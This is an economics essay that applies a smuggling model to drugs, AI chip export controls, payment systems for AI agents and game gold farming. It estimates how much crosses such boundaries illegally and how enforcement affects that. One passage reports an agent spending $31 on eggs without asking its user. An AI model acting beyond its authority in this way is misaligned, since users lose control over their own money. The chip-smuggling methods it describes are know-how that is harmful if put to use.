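The tax works only if the government still punishes untaxed sellers heavily enough to keep their costs at 200. Legal firms can then slightly undercut them, and few people sell illegally, so the government has fewer sellers to catch. It could set a higher tax and reduce drug use further if it also raised the costs of untaxed sellers.

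The argument assumes that the government can impose the right punishments on untaxed sellers, that it puts the revenue to some use, and that legalisation itself does not make many more people want the drug. Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on this last point is unclear.

Cannabis gives reasons to doubt the other assumptions too. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, describes research showing that commercial legalisation in the United States led to lower prices, stronger products and more use among older users. The lower prices suggest that states set their taxes well below the level the theory recommends. But higher taxes would make illegal sales more profitable, and the tax argument leaves out the camouflage that the legal trade gives illegal growers. According to the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025), many illegal growers pretend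 to operate under state licences, and the police struggle to identify them. The agency enforces the federal ban, so it has an interest in reporting such problems, but Australia's experience with tobacco also shows that sellers can evade a high tax on a legal good on a large scale.

### More prison, cheaper cocaine

Caulkins and Reuter estimate that an American cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by about three quarters. The theory instead predicts that if compensation for the risk of prison makes up 24% of the price, a fivefold rise in that risk should nearly double the price.

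One possible answer is that sales grew faster than enforcement. A seller's risk depends on the amount of enforcement per kilogram sold, not on the total. If sales grow tenfold and enforcement only fivefold, each seller's risk halves. Mark Kleiman, a drug policy researcher, called this "enforcement swamping". It could also explain why heroin became cheaper, since the same police often had to deal with both heroin dealers and the boom in cocaine.

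This explanation fits the early 1980s best, when cocaine sales may have grown faster than the number of imprisoned sellers. It cannot explain the fall in price after 1985, because the risk to each seller was rising by then, according to Caulkins and Reuter's figures. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that the industry was still becoming more efficient in the 1980s, as smugglers found new routes and full-time street dealers replaced people who sold to their friends. The slower decline after 1990 may reflect weaker demand and less violence. But if violence made up a third of the price, eliminating it entirely would cut the price by only a third.

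Sellers may also respond slowly to tougher sentences because they misjudge the risk or discount a distant prison term. People leaving prison often struggle to find legal work and return to dealing, so arrested sellers are easier to replace.

Enforcement may still have had an effect. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study by Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt, who estimated that cocaine would have become even cheaper without the tougher sentences. If so, enforcement raised the price, but other forces lowered it by more. That is still a poor result for a policy that kept about 500,000 people behind bars for drug offences at any one time.

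### Stopping a market before it forms

The same reasoning suggests that enforcement works best against a small market. In the base case of the break-even condition, the good costs 100 outside, hiding it costs 5 and the fine is 50. Suppose officers can catch 100 crossings a year, however many are attempted.

| Crossings a year | Detection probability | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 43.75 |
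| 720 | 13.9% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 22.2 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 8.2 |

If the price gap is 30, smuggling loses money at 500 crossings a year and makes money at 1,000. The *tipping point* is 720 crossings. Below it, smugglers give up and the trade shrinks. Above it, each new smuggler makes crossing safer for the others, so the trade grows until extra supply narrows the price gap or the government hires more officers. The same 100 captures can prevent a market from forming but are nearly useless once thousands of shipments are crossing.

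Caulkins and Reuter add other reasons why small markets are fragile. Buyers and sellers have trouble finding one another. New importers usually learn the trade from existing ones, so arresting a few importers in a small market can leave demand unmet, whereas in a large market the remaining importers order more. In most models of drug markets, the tipping point is low. By the time use reaches a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level, it is already high enough to keep growing.

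Caulkins and Reuter admit that there is almost no direct evidence that enforcement can keep a drug market from forming, because nobody collects good data on a market that never forms. Methamphetamine was common on the American West Coast long before it spread in Missouri, and enforcement may have caused the delay. They can name very few countries that shrank a mass market back to a small one. Communist China did so with opium in the 1950s, using coercion that a democracy could not.

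Large markets can still suffer sudden shortages. In Australia the price of a pure gram of heroin rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, and was still $1,500 two years later. Overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. Caulkins and Reuter think the most plausible cause was the break-up of a smuggling network, though other researchers disagree. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the street price of captagon, a stimulant made in Syria, reportedly doubled in some areas, and some users switched to methamphetamine (Dawan Africa's *UNODC warns global drug trade is rapidly evolving*). Governments cannot produce such shortages at will, and users may switch to a more harmful drug.

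### Cocaine in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports suggest that cocaine has become cheaper still. AlterNet's *'Cocaine has never been more affordable'*, retelling a Wall Street Journal story, puts the American price at $60–75 per pure gram, down about 25%. Particle.news's *Cheap, Purer Cocaine Floods U.S. as CJNG Expands, Fentanyl Use Falls* gives the same price but says it is roughly half that of five years earlier. Both quote the same researcher, Morgan Godvin, so they are not independent evidence. It is more certain that the price fell than by how much. According to the DEA, the average purity of wholesale cocaine in the United States rose from 86% to 88% in 2024, and seizures rose by 18% to 63 tonnes. If smugglers had been running short, they would probably have diluted their cocaine more.

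Cocaine seizures have grown worldwide without stopping the trade. The United Nations estimates that producers made 3,708 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, 34% more than the year before, and that authorities seized 2,275 tonnes, according to ReliefWeb. The true share of production seized is lower than the 61% these figures imply, because traffickers dilute much of the cocaine before it is seized. In Western and Central Europe, seizures rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023 while consumption also rose sharply, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026).

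A loss rate that high would ruin most legal businesses, but cocaine is very cheap to replace near its source. If officers took 60% of it soon after export, traffickers would have to ship 2.5 kilograms for each one that arrived. Caulkins and Reuter report an export price of about $2,400 per pure kilogram, so the extra 1.5 kilograms would add only $3.60 to the cost of each gram that arrived. Aziani compares seizures to a random tax for this reason, and notes that more seizures can increase production. Cocaine seized closer to the buyer costs far more to replace.

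### Smuggled AI chips

The American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China is a more recent test of how quickly an illegal market can form. The United States imposed it in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. The think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips into China in 2023, or possibly a few thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The estimates use different methods, but even if smugglers brought in 3,000 chips in 2023, the trade grew more than fiftyfold in a year, which is faster than any enforcement agency expands. The budget of the agency that polices the ban is still a fraction of the money involved in the trade, according to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*.

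Epoch AI, a research group, measures the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its central estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of all AI computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. One adds up alleged cases of diversion, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the sum to account for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. Sellers there can advertise openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

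The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been discovered, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based these figures partly on discovery rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The share discovered differs from the detection probability in the break-even condition, because investigators often discover a scheme only after the chips have reached China.

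Trade records are a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The evasion gap is therefore about −1.8. It is negative because these smugglers have to deceive the exporting country, not the importing country as tariff evaders do. The difference between the two records is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though goods that only pass through Malaysia could explain part of it.

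Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI lists one case in which chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which chips worth $180 million sold for only $230 million. These cases date from 2024 and 2025, and prices may have changed since.

The markup is modest compared with the value of the chips, so seizures hurt chip smugglers more than they hurt cocaine exporters. Ignoring fines and other costs, a smuggler who sells at 1.5 times the purchase price breaks even if officers seize a third of the chips, and one who sells at twice the purchase price breaks even if they seize half. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). The group allegedly exported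 74 of the servers, and officers seized the other 56, worth over $15 million, at the border (Mills, *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, 2026). If the group had paid for all 130, then by the same calculation it would have lost money selling the 74 at 1.5 times the purchase price and made money selling them at twice the purchase price.

The Taiwanese group allegedly forged documents and staged a fake inspection of a data centre. In similar American cases, a front company buys the chips, the paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026, two of whom have pleaded guilty. Penalties also depend on where officers catch smugglers. Breaking American export rules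 is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors there had to use other charges, such as breach of trust.

The small number of suppliers should make chip smuggling easier to control than the cocaine trade. About a million Americans sell cocaine in a year, while Nvidia and a few server manufacturers supply most of the smuggled chips and keep records of their customers. Better checks on where servers end up could therefore reach much of the trade. But suppliers' employees can profit from the smuggling they are supposed to prevent, as the charges against the Nvidia manager show.

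### What a leaking ban still achieves

A ban can keep a good expensive even when smuggling is common. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that illegality and a modest amount of enforcement produce most of the increase in drug prices, and that tougher enforcement adds little. They suggest that the United States could cut its number of drug prisoners from 500,000 to 250,000 with only a small effect on drug use. Their suggestion is a judgement rather than a measured result, but the fall in cocaine prices during two decades of rising imprisonment supports it.

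A rough calculation suggests that if a leaking ban on AI chips made every buyer in China pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, purchases would fall by 18–29% with a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, and by 33–50% with an elasticity of −1. Nobody has measured the elasticity. Chinese companies also have legal alternatives. They can buy domestic chips, and American rules generally permit them to rent computing power abroad.

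Legal alternatives can also reduce smuggling. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the ban, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. When the United States stopped H20 sales between April and July 2025, smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of other chips into China. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States allowed the H20 again, although China then restricted imports of it. In December 2025 the American government announced plans to allow sales of the more powerful H200 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). This could reduce smuggling, but only by letting China legally buy some of the computing power that the ban was meant to deny it.

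Export controls on chipmaking equipment may hold up better than the ban on chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that these controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale that advanced AI requires. Unlike smuggled chips, which add to China's computing power once, smuggled equipment could keep producing more chips.

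## Fitting the model to an AI agent economy

Governments drew all the boundaries discussed so far, but an economy of AI agents has hardly any boundary yet, so someone would have to build one. In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified agent economies by their origin and their *permeability*. An agent economy can arise by design, for example as a place for safe experiments, or by accident, as companies put agents to work. Its permeability is the extent to which events in the agent economy and in the human economy can affect each other. In a fully permeable economy that arose by accident, agents would buy and sell in existing markets. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people decide otherwise.

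They see good reasons for partial insulation. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts to one, so a failure could spread before anyone stops it. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Fraud between agents would cost people real money in an open economy but would stay contained in a sealed one. Inequality could also spread, because more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals for their users.

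One way to insulate the agent economy is to give it a separate currency. Agents would pay each other in it, and their owners could exchange it for ordinary money under some human supervision. Agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, so Tomašev and colleagues conclude that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". No single actor can decide how permeable the economy is, because if one platform makes its agents use a separate currency, customers can move to another that takes dollars. Insulation therefore depends on many parties cooperating.

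The smuggling model covers only leakage, meaning crossings that break the rules, but permeability also includes crossings that are allowed. If the two currencies could be exchanged freely, an agent economy would be highly permeable but have no currency leakage, because every conversion would be allowed. A crash could also spread without anyone breaking a rule, for example if a company that depended on its agents' earnings went bankrupt.

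### How agents pay in 2026

The main payment systems for agents use ordinary money or a close substitute. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, describes several built on existing card and payment networks. ChatGPT users can buy products inside a conversation, Google offers checkout within its AI search, and an Amazon assistant can complete purchases on other companies' websites. Visa and Mastercard are developing ways to register agents and distinguish them from malicious bots. Davidovic and Tourpe say adoption is still at an early stage.

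Software can also pay with cryptocurrency through x402, a standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent asks a website for data, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator checks it, records it on a public blockchain and pays the network fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers use x402 to give agents a budget for computing power, data and code tools. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, an amount that card fees could exceed.

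Outsiders can count x402 payments because the blockchain is public, but the totals are misleading. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the main blockchain for x402, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, with wallets paying themselves or sending money round a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked. Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of independent trade to between $0.19 million and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments to a publicly listed service from an apparently unconnected wallet, and the upper one counts everything they could not show to be fictitious.

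Even the independent payments may not come from AI agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) began with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing suspicious flows left $25.6 million, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looked like the work of agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in some 16 months. The test may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

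Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which counts every payment of the same technical form. Almost all of the $2.6 billion went through a single bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains, and almost none of it came from AI agents.

Growth is also uncertain. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049. That is about $21,300 a day, less than a seventh of the daily average in Ling and colleagues' data. The two studies used different lists of facilitators, which may explain some of the difference, and much of the earlier value was fictitious. Even so, the comparison does not support the prediction of exponential growth that Grigera Naón quotes from Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm. Nor does Hodge's finding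 that the number of active agents fell back after a mid-year peak.

The smuggling model depends more on which currency agents use than on how much they trade. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value were in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. An agent's owner can normally exchange USDC for dollars at very close to that price, so a black market in it would offer almost no profit. Agents that pay by card already use ordinary money. **Agents that pay in ordinary money face no currency gap, so the smuggling model applies only where some other barrier creates a price gap.** Government taxes and bans on products are such barriers, and the reward for evading them is the same whether a person or an agent places the order.

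### Where a price gap could come from

A separate agent currency would create a price gap if its operator limited conversion. Suppose the operator sells credits at $1 each and buys them back at the same price, but lets each owner cash in only 1,000 a month. An owner whose agents have earned 50,000 credits would need more than four years to cash them in, and might prefer to sell them now for 70 cents each. The buyer, who needs credits to pay for computing, saves 30 cents on each. At that price a dollar costs 1.43 credits instead of the official 1, a parallel premium of 43%.

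Credits can also be worth more than their official price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same initial amount of agent currency so that their agents bargain with equal purchasing power. If a credit officially costs $1 but nobody may buy more than a fixed allotment, a company that needs more computing time might pay $1.50 for one. Users who have little use for their credits would then gain by selling them, and richer users would regain the advantage the equal allotments were meant to remove. People could also profit by inventing extra users to claim more credits, which is why Tomašev and colleagues propose checking that each account belongs to a different person.

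The direction of the gap depends on which side of the exchange the operator rations. If anyone can buy or sell unlimited credits for $1, there is no gap but also little insulation.

Currency is only one of the things that could cross.

| What crosses | Barrier that would create a price gap | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A limit on buying credits or cashing them in | Owners with spare credits, and the people who buy from them |
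| Computing time | A low price reserved for agents inside | Anyone who resells it to outside customers |
| Data | A licence that allows use only inside | The reseller and the outside buyer, at the data owner's expense |
| Services | A rule that agents must work for credits | The agent's owner and a client who pays in dollars |

The agent's owner, not the agent, usually gains from leakage. The losers are harder to identify than in tariff evasion, where the treasury loses revenue. If the barrier exists to contain crashes, leakage harms people who had no part in the trade, as smuggled plants do when they spread a disease.

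### What a transaction log can detect

Every payment on a public blockchain is visible, but the detection probability can still be well below 100%, because investigators also need to know who controls the two wallets and what the payment was for. A log might show an agent paying 10,000 credits for a report worth 100, but not the dollars that the seller's owner paid in return outside the agent economy. This is misinvoicing, with the log in place of a customs declaration. The evasion gap would not reveal it, because buyer and seller share one record. A price filter would not help much either, since a custom report has no standard price.

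They can also trace the money that funds the wallets. Ling and colleagues traced 337 wallets to one source, which had given each of them $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and the hub returned 98% of the $415,765 it received to the original source. These transfers don't show why the money went in a circle. A company that holds money for its customers' agents may also fund many wallets from one account.

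Camouflage could be very cheap in such a system. Ling and colleagues estimate that repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in network fees, or about a quarter of a cent each, which facilitators would pay. Someone hiding a few illegal transfers among many harmless ones would spend far less than a cigarette smuggler who has to buy and sell real packs. Payments by agents also escape many ordinary checks because, as Hodge points out, each is too small to attract attention and there are too many for people to review.

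Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers watch the market, freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to human experts. Tamper-proof records and standard audit trails would let investigators reconstruct what happened. They also want to protect users' privacy with cryptographic proofs, which can make an agent's transactions hard to link. These aims conflict, since Ling and colleagues found the circular payments by linking transactions. Strong privacy would probably lower the detection probability unless an authorised investigator could still make those links.

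### The gatekeepers

In most cases the gatekeepers would be companies. Card networks, banks and facilitators decide which payments go through, and cryptocurrency exchanges decide who can turn tokens into ordinary money. Denton, a member of the Bank of England's staff, argues in the blog post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that these firms are a practical point of control because they are few and can both observe and block payments. On Base, the largest facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments in Ling and colleagues' data.

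If agents had their own currency, the most important gatekeeper would be whoever ran its official exchange. As in Madagascar's customs service, automation would not by itself prevent corruption, because someone would still set the conversion limits and grant exemptions.

### Who can be punished

Xu (2026) observes in *The Agent Economy* that agents have no legal identity and that nobody can imprison or meaningfully fine them. A person or company now holds the bank account or cryptographic keys behind each agent, so any fine has to fall on that person or company.

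It is often unclear which party should pay when a payment goes wrong. Davidovic and Tourpe say that liability may depend on whether the agent exceeded its authority, and that existing rules deal poorly with an agent that misdirects money by mistake. Denton describes a harmless case in which an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist who was using it. Long chains of payments make responsibility even harder to assign. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong after agents have passed the money on to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation.

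Xu would do the opposite and make agents independent of human finance. They would own assets and build a public record of their work, which they could pledge as collateral instead of money. An agent that broke an agreement would damage its record and lose future business. But like a fine on a poor courier, this penalty would do little to deter an agent with $20 and no reputation, which has almost nothing to lose. Xu also wants agents to be able to create an identity as soon as they start running, so an agent with a bad record could return under a new name. A reputation deters cheating only if it is worth more than the gain from cheating and is hard to replace.

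### Registered wallets, mandates and caps

Central bank and IMF staff have suggested controls that would affect most of these terms, although neither institution has adopted them as policy. Denton's list includes compulsory registration of wallets controlled by agents, limits on what agents may buy and how much they may spend, alerts for unusual activity, and powers to cut off dangerous agents. People would keep their existing freedom to use their own money.

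Davidovic and Tourpe want to separate an agent's decision to pay from the payment itself. An agent could propose a purchase, but a system with fixed rules would check it against a *mandate*, a signed record of what the owner has allowed the agent to do. They also discuss verified identities for agents, audit trails and human approval for large or risky payments. Waiting for approval can delay a payment and leave someone else short of money.

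In the smuggling model, registration and audit trails raise the probability of detection, while mandates help show who should pay a fine. Registration works only if it is hard to avoid. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agent identities on 26 blockchains, but Hodge reports that most participants in x402 do not use the voluntary registers to declare who owns an agent.

A spending cap on a wallet has to apply to total spending, because a cap on single payments would hardly affect a market where most payments are below 10 cents. A cap can also give owners a reason to evade it, even when agents pay in dollars. If an agent may spend $500 a day and its owner could make a 10% profit on another $500 of purchases, the owner would gain up to $50 a day by making them through an account registered to a person. To enforce the cap, the payment company would have to recognise that those purchases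 came from an agent, which the payment record alone does not show.

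## Predicting leakage as an agent economy grows

Nobody has yet run a large agent economy with its own currency and limits on conversion, so any forecast of its leakage has to be based on other boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues make one claim about growth, which is that insulation depends on the agent economy's share of all economic activity and may only ever be partial. That claim concerns permeability rather than leakage. This section's predictions about leakage are inferences from the smuggling model, and nobody has tested them on AI agents.

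### Growth without a price gap

Suppose someone builds a channel for moving value across the boundary illegally, such as a set of accounts, some software and a list of outside buyers. Let g be the price gap as a fraction of the value moved, k the running cost per dollar, and F the fine per dollar if the operator catches the crossing and confiscates the money. Opening the channel costs C, and it carries a total value of V. Using it pays on average when

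(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1 + k + pF + C/V

If g is zero, the left side can't exceed 1 and the right side can't be less than 1, so crossing is never profitable. This holds whether the agent economy is worth a million dollars or a trillion, so growth matters only if it changes one of the terms. Similarly, the price of gold in India doubled at a constant duty without an increase in smuggling.

### Four ways growth can matter

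Growth alone can widen the gap between the official and parallel rates if the conversion limit stays fixed. Suppose agents' owners want to turn 5 million credits a month into dollars. The operator redeems up to 1 million a month at $1 each, and outside businesses spend $4 million a month on credits whatever the price, so the other 4 million also sell for $1. If agents' earnings double and nothing else changes, owners have 9 million credits to sell for the same $4 million, and the price falls to 44 cents. A dollar then costs 2.25 credits, a parallel premium of 125%. If the redemption limit and the businesses' spending had also doubled, the price would have stayed at $1.

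Growth can also spread the cost of opening a channel over more value. In the table, opening a channel costs $10,000, running it costs one cent per dollar moved, the probability of detection is 5%, and the fine equals the value moved.

| Value moved through the channel | Fixed cost per dollar | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 cents | 22.1% |
| $308,000 | 3.2 cents | 15.0% |
| $1 million | 1 cent | 12.6% |
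| $10 million | 0.1 cents | 11.7% |

A gap of 15% is safe if a channel can carry only $100,000, but it causes leakage if the channel can carry $10 million. Leakage at a given gap depends on how much one channel can carry, which need not grow with the economy. If an agent economy grows tenfold by adding small owners who each act alone, no channel gets any bigger.

Reviewers inspect a smaller share of transactions if their number grows more slowly than the number of transactions. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen transactions a day. The next table leaves out the fixed cost.

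| Transactions a day | Detection probability | Break-even gap | Fine needed for a 15% break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 11.6% | 1.65 times the value moved |
| 100,000 | 1% | 3.0% | 13 times |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.2% | 139 times |

Few owners could pay a fine of 139 times the value they moved. At a million transactions a day, a channel carrying $100,000 would still need a gap of 11.2% once the fixed cost of setting it up is included, so that cost would protect the boundary far better than the reviewers would.

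Finally, growth raises the value of an exemption from the conversion limit. At a 15% gap, an exemption is worth $15,000 to someone moving $100,000 and $1.5 million to someone moving $10 million. The salary of the employee who grants exemptions probably does not rise a hundredfold, and neither does the loss from being fired, just as a customs officer's expected loss did not grow with the cargo.

### What happened to game gold

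Online games are the nearest thing to a test. Players of games such as World of Warcraft and RuneScape earn a currency, usually called gold, by killing monsters or gathering materials, and spend it on equipment that other players sell. Most operators forbid players to sell gold for real money, but players with more money than time have a reason to buy it from those with time to earn it. *Gold farming* is the production of gold for sale, by low-paid workers or by bots, programs that play automatically. Heeks (2010), in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, estimated that it employed about 400,000 people, mostly in China, and that the trade was worth over $1 billion a year. He also cites an estimate of more than $10 billion, so the size of the market was very uncertain.

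In-game gold became much cheaper as more firms entered the trade. A hundred pieces of World of Warcraft gold cost $10 in June 2005 and 84 cents in November 2009. Across eight games, prices fell by about 85% on average. Early sellers' profits had reportedly been 265% of their operating costs, and competition removed most of that, as the model predicts. The trade continued at the lower prices because production costs had fallen too. A worker who once made 200–300 gold in a twelve-hour shift could later make 100 an hour fairly easily.

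The evidence for the effect of fixed costs is weaker. Gold farms stayed small, typically with a few dozen workers, because each additional worker needed another computer, internet connection and account. Websites, payment systems and advertising were fixed costs, but brokers could pay for them and serve many farms. A small owner in an agent economy might likewise rent a channel instead of building one. The $308,000 in the first table would then apply to the broker's total business, and the owner could leak a few hundred dollars at a time.

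### Closing the boundary and opening it again

In January 2008 Jagex, the British company that runs RuneScape, came close to sealing the game's economy. A gold seller hands over gold inside the game and gets nothing back there, because the buyer pays outside it. Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* therefore announced a ban on trades that gained either player more than 3,000 gold in 15 minutes. The company had already changed duels, parties and shops to stop players using them to pass gold covertly, and it now hid valuable dropped items from other players. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* raised the limit to as much as 30,000 for experienced members.

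At 3,000 gold every 15 minutes, a seller would have needed 83 hours to deliver a million gold. Even at the higher limit, delivery would have taken more than eight hours, and by Heeks's figures a million gold sold for only about $4.50 in late 2009. But websites were still quoting that price almost two years after the ban, so some of the trade had probably survived.

The barrier also hurt honest players. Jagex listed ten ordinary activities that it had to provide new methods for, such as helping a friend or sharing what a monster dropped. The game designer Raph Koster argues in *Does trading suck?* that stopping gold sales completely would require removing every form of trade and help between players, even healing. This is close to Tomašev and colleagues' view that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. When Jagex held a vote on restoring free trade, players cast over 1.2 million ballots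 and more than 91% were in favour, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011).

The return of free trade in February 2011 made the boundary easier to cross, and leakage rose sharply. Engadget reported an "explosion" of gold farming and botting after the change. Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012) describes developers spending days on changes to stop bots, each of which bot makers got around within hours, until Jagex carried out a mass ban. Neither account includes a count, but the episode is good evidence that the restrictions had been limiting leakage.

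Closing a single route had less effect. In 2021 the duelling arena accounted for 38% of RuneScape's bans for real-money trading, according to Jagex's *Game Integrity* (2021). In 2022 Jagex closed the duelling arena in Old School RuneScape, a separate version based on the 2007 game. Players moved to "deathmatching", in which the loser of a fight drops valuable equipment for the winner. Two years later Jagex banned that too, saying it was mostly or always linked to real-money trading (GamesRadar's *After burning down an iconic MMO casino*).

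### When operators sold a legal alternative

Several operators have tried competing with gold sellers. In September 2013 Jagex began selling Bonds, which cost $5 and gave 14 days of membership. A player could buy a Bond with dollars and sell it to another player for gold, at a price they agreed on. Anyone who wanted to resell a Bond had to pay a 10% tax. Jagex's *An Important Message from Mod MMG* (2013) promised that Bonds would cut gold farmers out of the system.

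A month later Jagex said that the wealth gold farmers brought into the game had fallen by 81% (Rose, 2013, in *RuneScape's new 'Bond' system deals blow to gold farmers*). This figure comes from the company that was selling the Bonds, which was also improving its bot detection at the time. In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Jagex credits both measures for the low level of illegal activity. The 81% therefore probably overstates what the Bonds achieved alone.

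World of Warcraft introduced a similar Token in 2015. Eurogamer's *World of Warcraft and the battle against black market gold* reports that the black-market price of 300,000 gold fell from about $300 to $160 within a month. The same amount would have cost $240–300 through Tokens in America. Illegal sellers had to charge a third to nearly a half less because few buyers will risk a ban or fraud to save a few dollars. These prices come from one buyer, though a Chinese gold seller also told Eurogamer that the Token had hurt business. A spokesperson for a marketplace where players sell gold said it had seen little impact, since many of its users wanted cash rather than game time.

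That preference points to a limit of these schemes, which is that Bonds and Tokens let players turn dollars into gold but not gold into dollars. Someone with spare gold can only get membership and other benefits for it, so a gold farmer who wants dollars still has to sell illegally. In an agent economy, owners whose agents earn credits would often be in the same position, so an exchange that only sold credits would not relieve the main source of pressure, which is owners wanting to turn credits into dollars.

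Black-market gold was still on sale in Old School RuneScape eight years after Bonds gave players a legal way to buy it. In *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022) tracked prices in 2021–22. Illegal sellers charged an average of 49.5 cents per million gold. The same amount bought through Bonds cost $4.17 by one of the paper's figures and $1.45 by another, so the illegal price was 12% or 34% of the legal one. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues interpret the difference as compensation for the buyer's risk, though some of it may also reflect how cheaply bots produce gold.

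In December 2021 Jagex began taxing most sales on the game's main exchange at 1%, which raised gold farmers' costs. The illegal price did not change detectably. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues conclude that the tax hardly affected the illegal trade, but their test could not have detected the effect the model predicts. If sellers had passed on the whole 1%, the price would have risen by half a cent, and individual sellers' prices already ranged from 45 to 58 cents. The test also used only prices, so it could not measure the volume of illegal trade.

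Legalizing trade across a boundary can greatly increase its total volume. Sony opened an official exchange, Station Exchange, on two servers of its game EverQuest II. Heeks compares the $46 a year that players spent there with an average of $10 per player on gold farming generally. He suggests that fear of fraud had suppressed about 78% of the trade. Players who liked buying gold may have chosen those servers, which would exaggerate the difference.

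### Bans by the million

Jagex has greatly increased its enforcement. It banned 237,923 bots from Old School RuneScape in October 2017 (Jagex, *Protecting Game Integrity*, 2017) and 4.29 million accounts in 2025 (Jagex, *Player Support*, 2025). By early June 2026 it had banned another 6.2 million, or more than a million a month (Notebookcheck, *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again*, 2026).

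More bans could mean better detection or just more bots. The 2026 campaign seems to have reduced botting, because goods that bots used to supply became 40–90% more expensive and players found once-crowded farming areas empty. It is less clear whether the effect will last. Notebookcheck reports that some bot farmers are holding large stocks of spare accounts until enforcement eases. Earlier crackdowns wore off. When the operator of EVE Online banned hundreds of gold farmers in 2009, the game's currency rose by 72% against the dollar, but Heeks found that the longer trend was still downward.

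Each ban costs a bot farmer very little. Jagex removed 26.8 trillion gold from Old School RuneScape in 2025, or about 6 million for each banned account, which is worth about $3 at the black-market price of 2021–22. In September 2025, Jagex increased the penalties for buying gold. Buyers have more to lose than bot farmers because they may have spent years on the accounts they are risking.

Gatekeepers have also been a weakness here. PC Gamer's *UK judge rules that RuneScape gold is fair game* describes a former Jagex developer accused of taking gold from 68 players' accounts and selling it for Bitcoin. Jagex valued the gold at over $700,000, which is more than the company confiscated from 200,000 average bans at $3 each. TechSpot reports that a court has sentenced the developer.

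### Why an agent economy might leak less

The calculation with 1,000 human reviewers may be too pessimistic, because software can check every transaction. Unlike a customs service, an operator can also see every transfer inside its system, freeze accounts instantly and rewrite the rules overnight. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018) used such records to find illegal trade. It analysed about 6 million trades among more than 200,000 players of the Korean game Lineage, looking for groups of accounts whose trading pattern suggested gold selling. It had to check its estimates against data from two gold-trading websites, because the payments were made outside the game and the game's records could not show who had made them.

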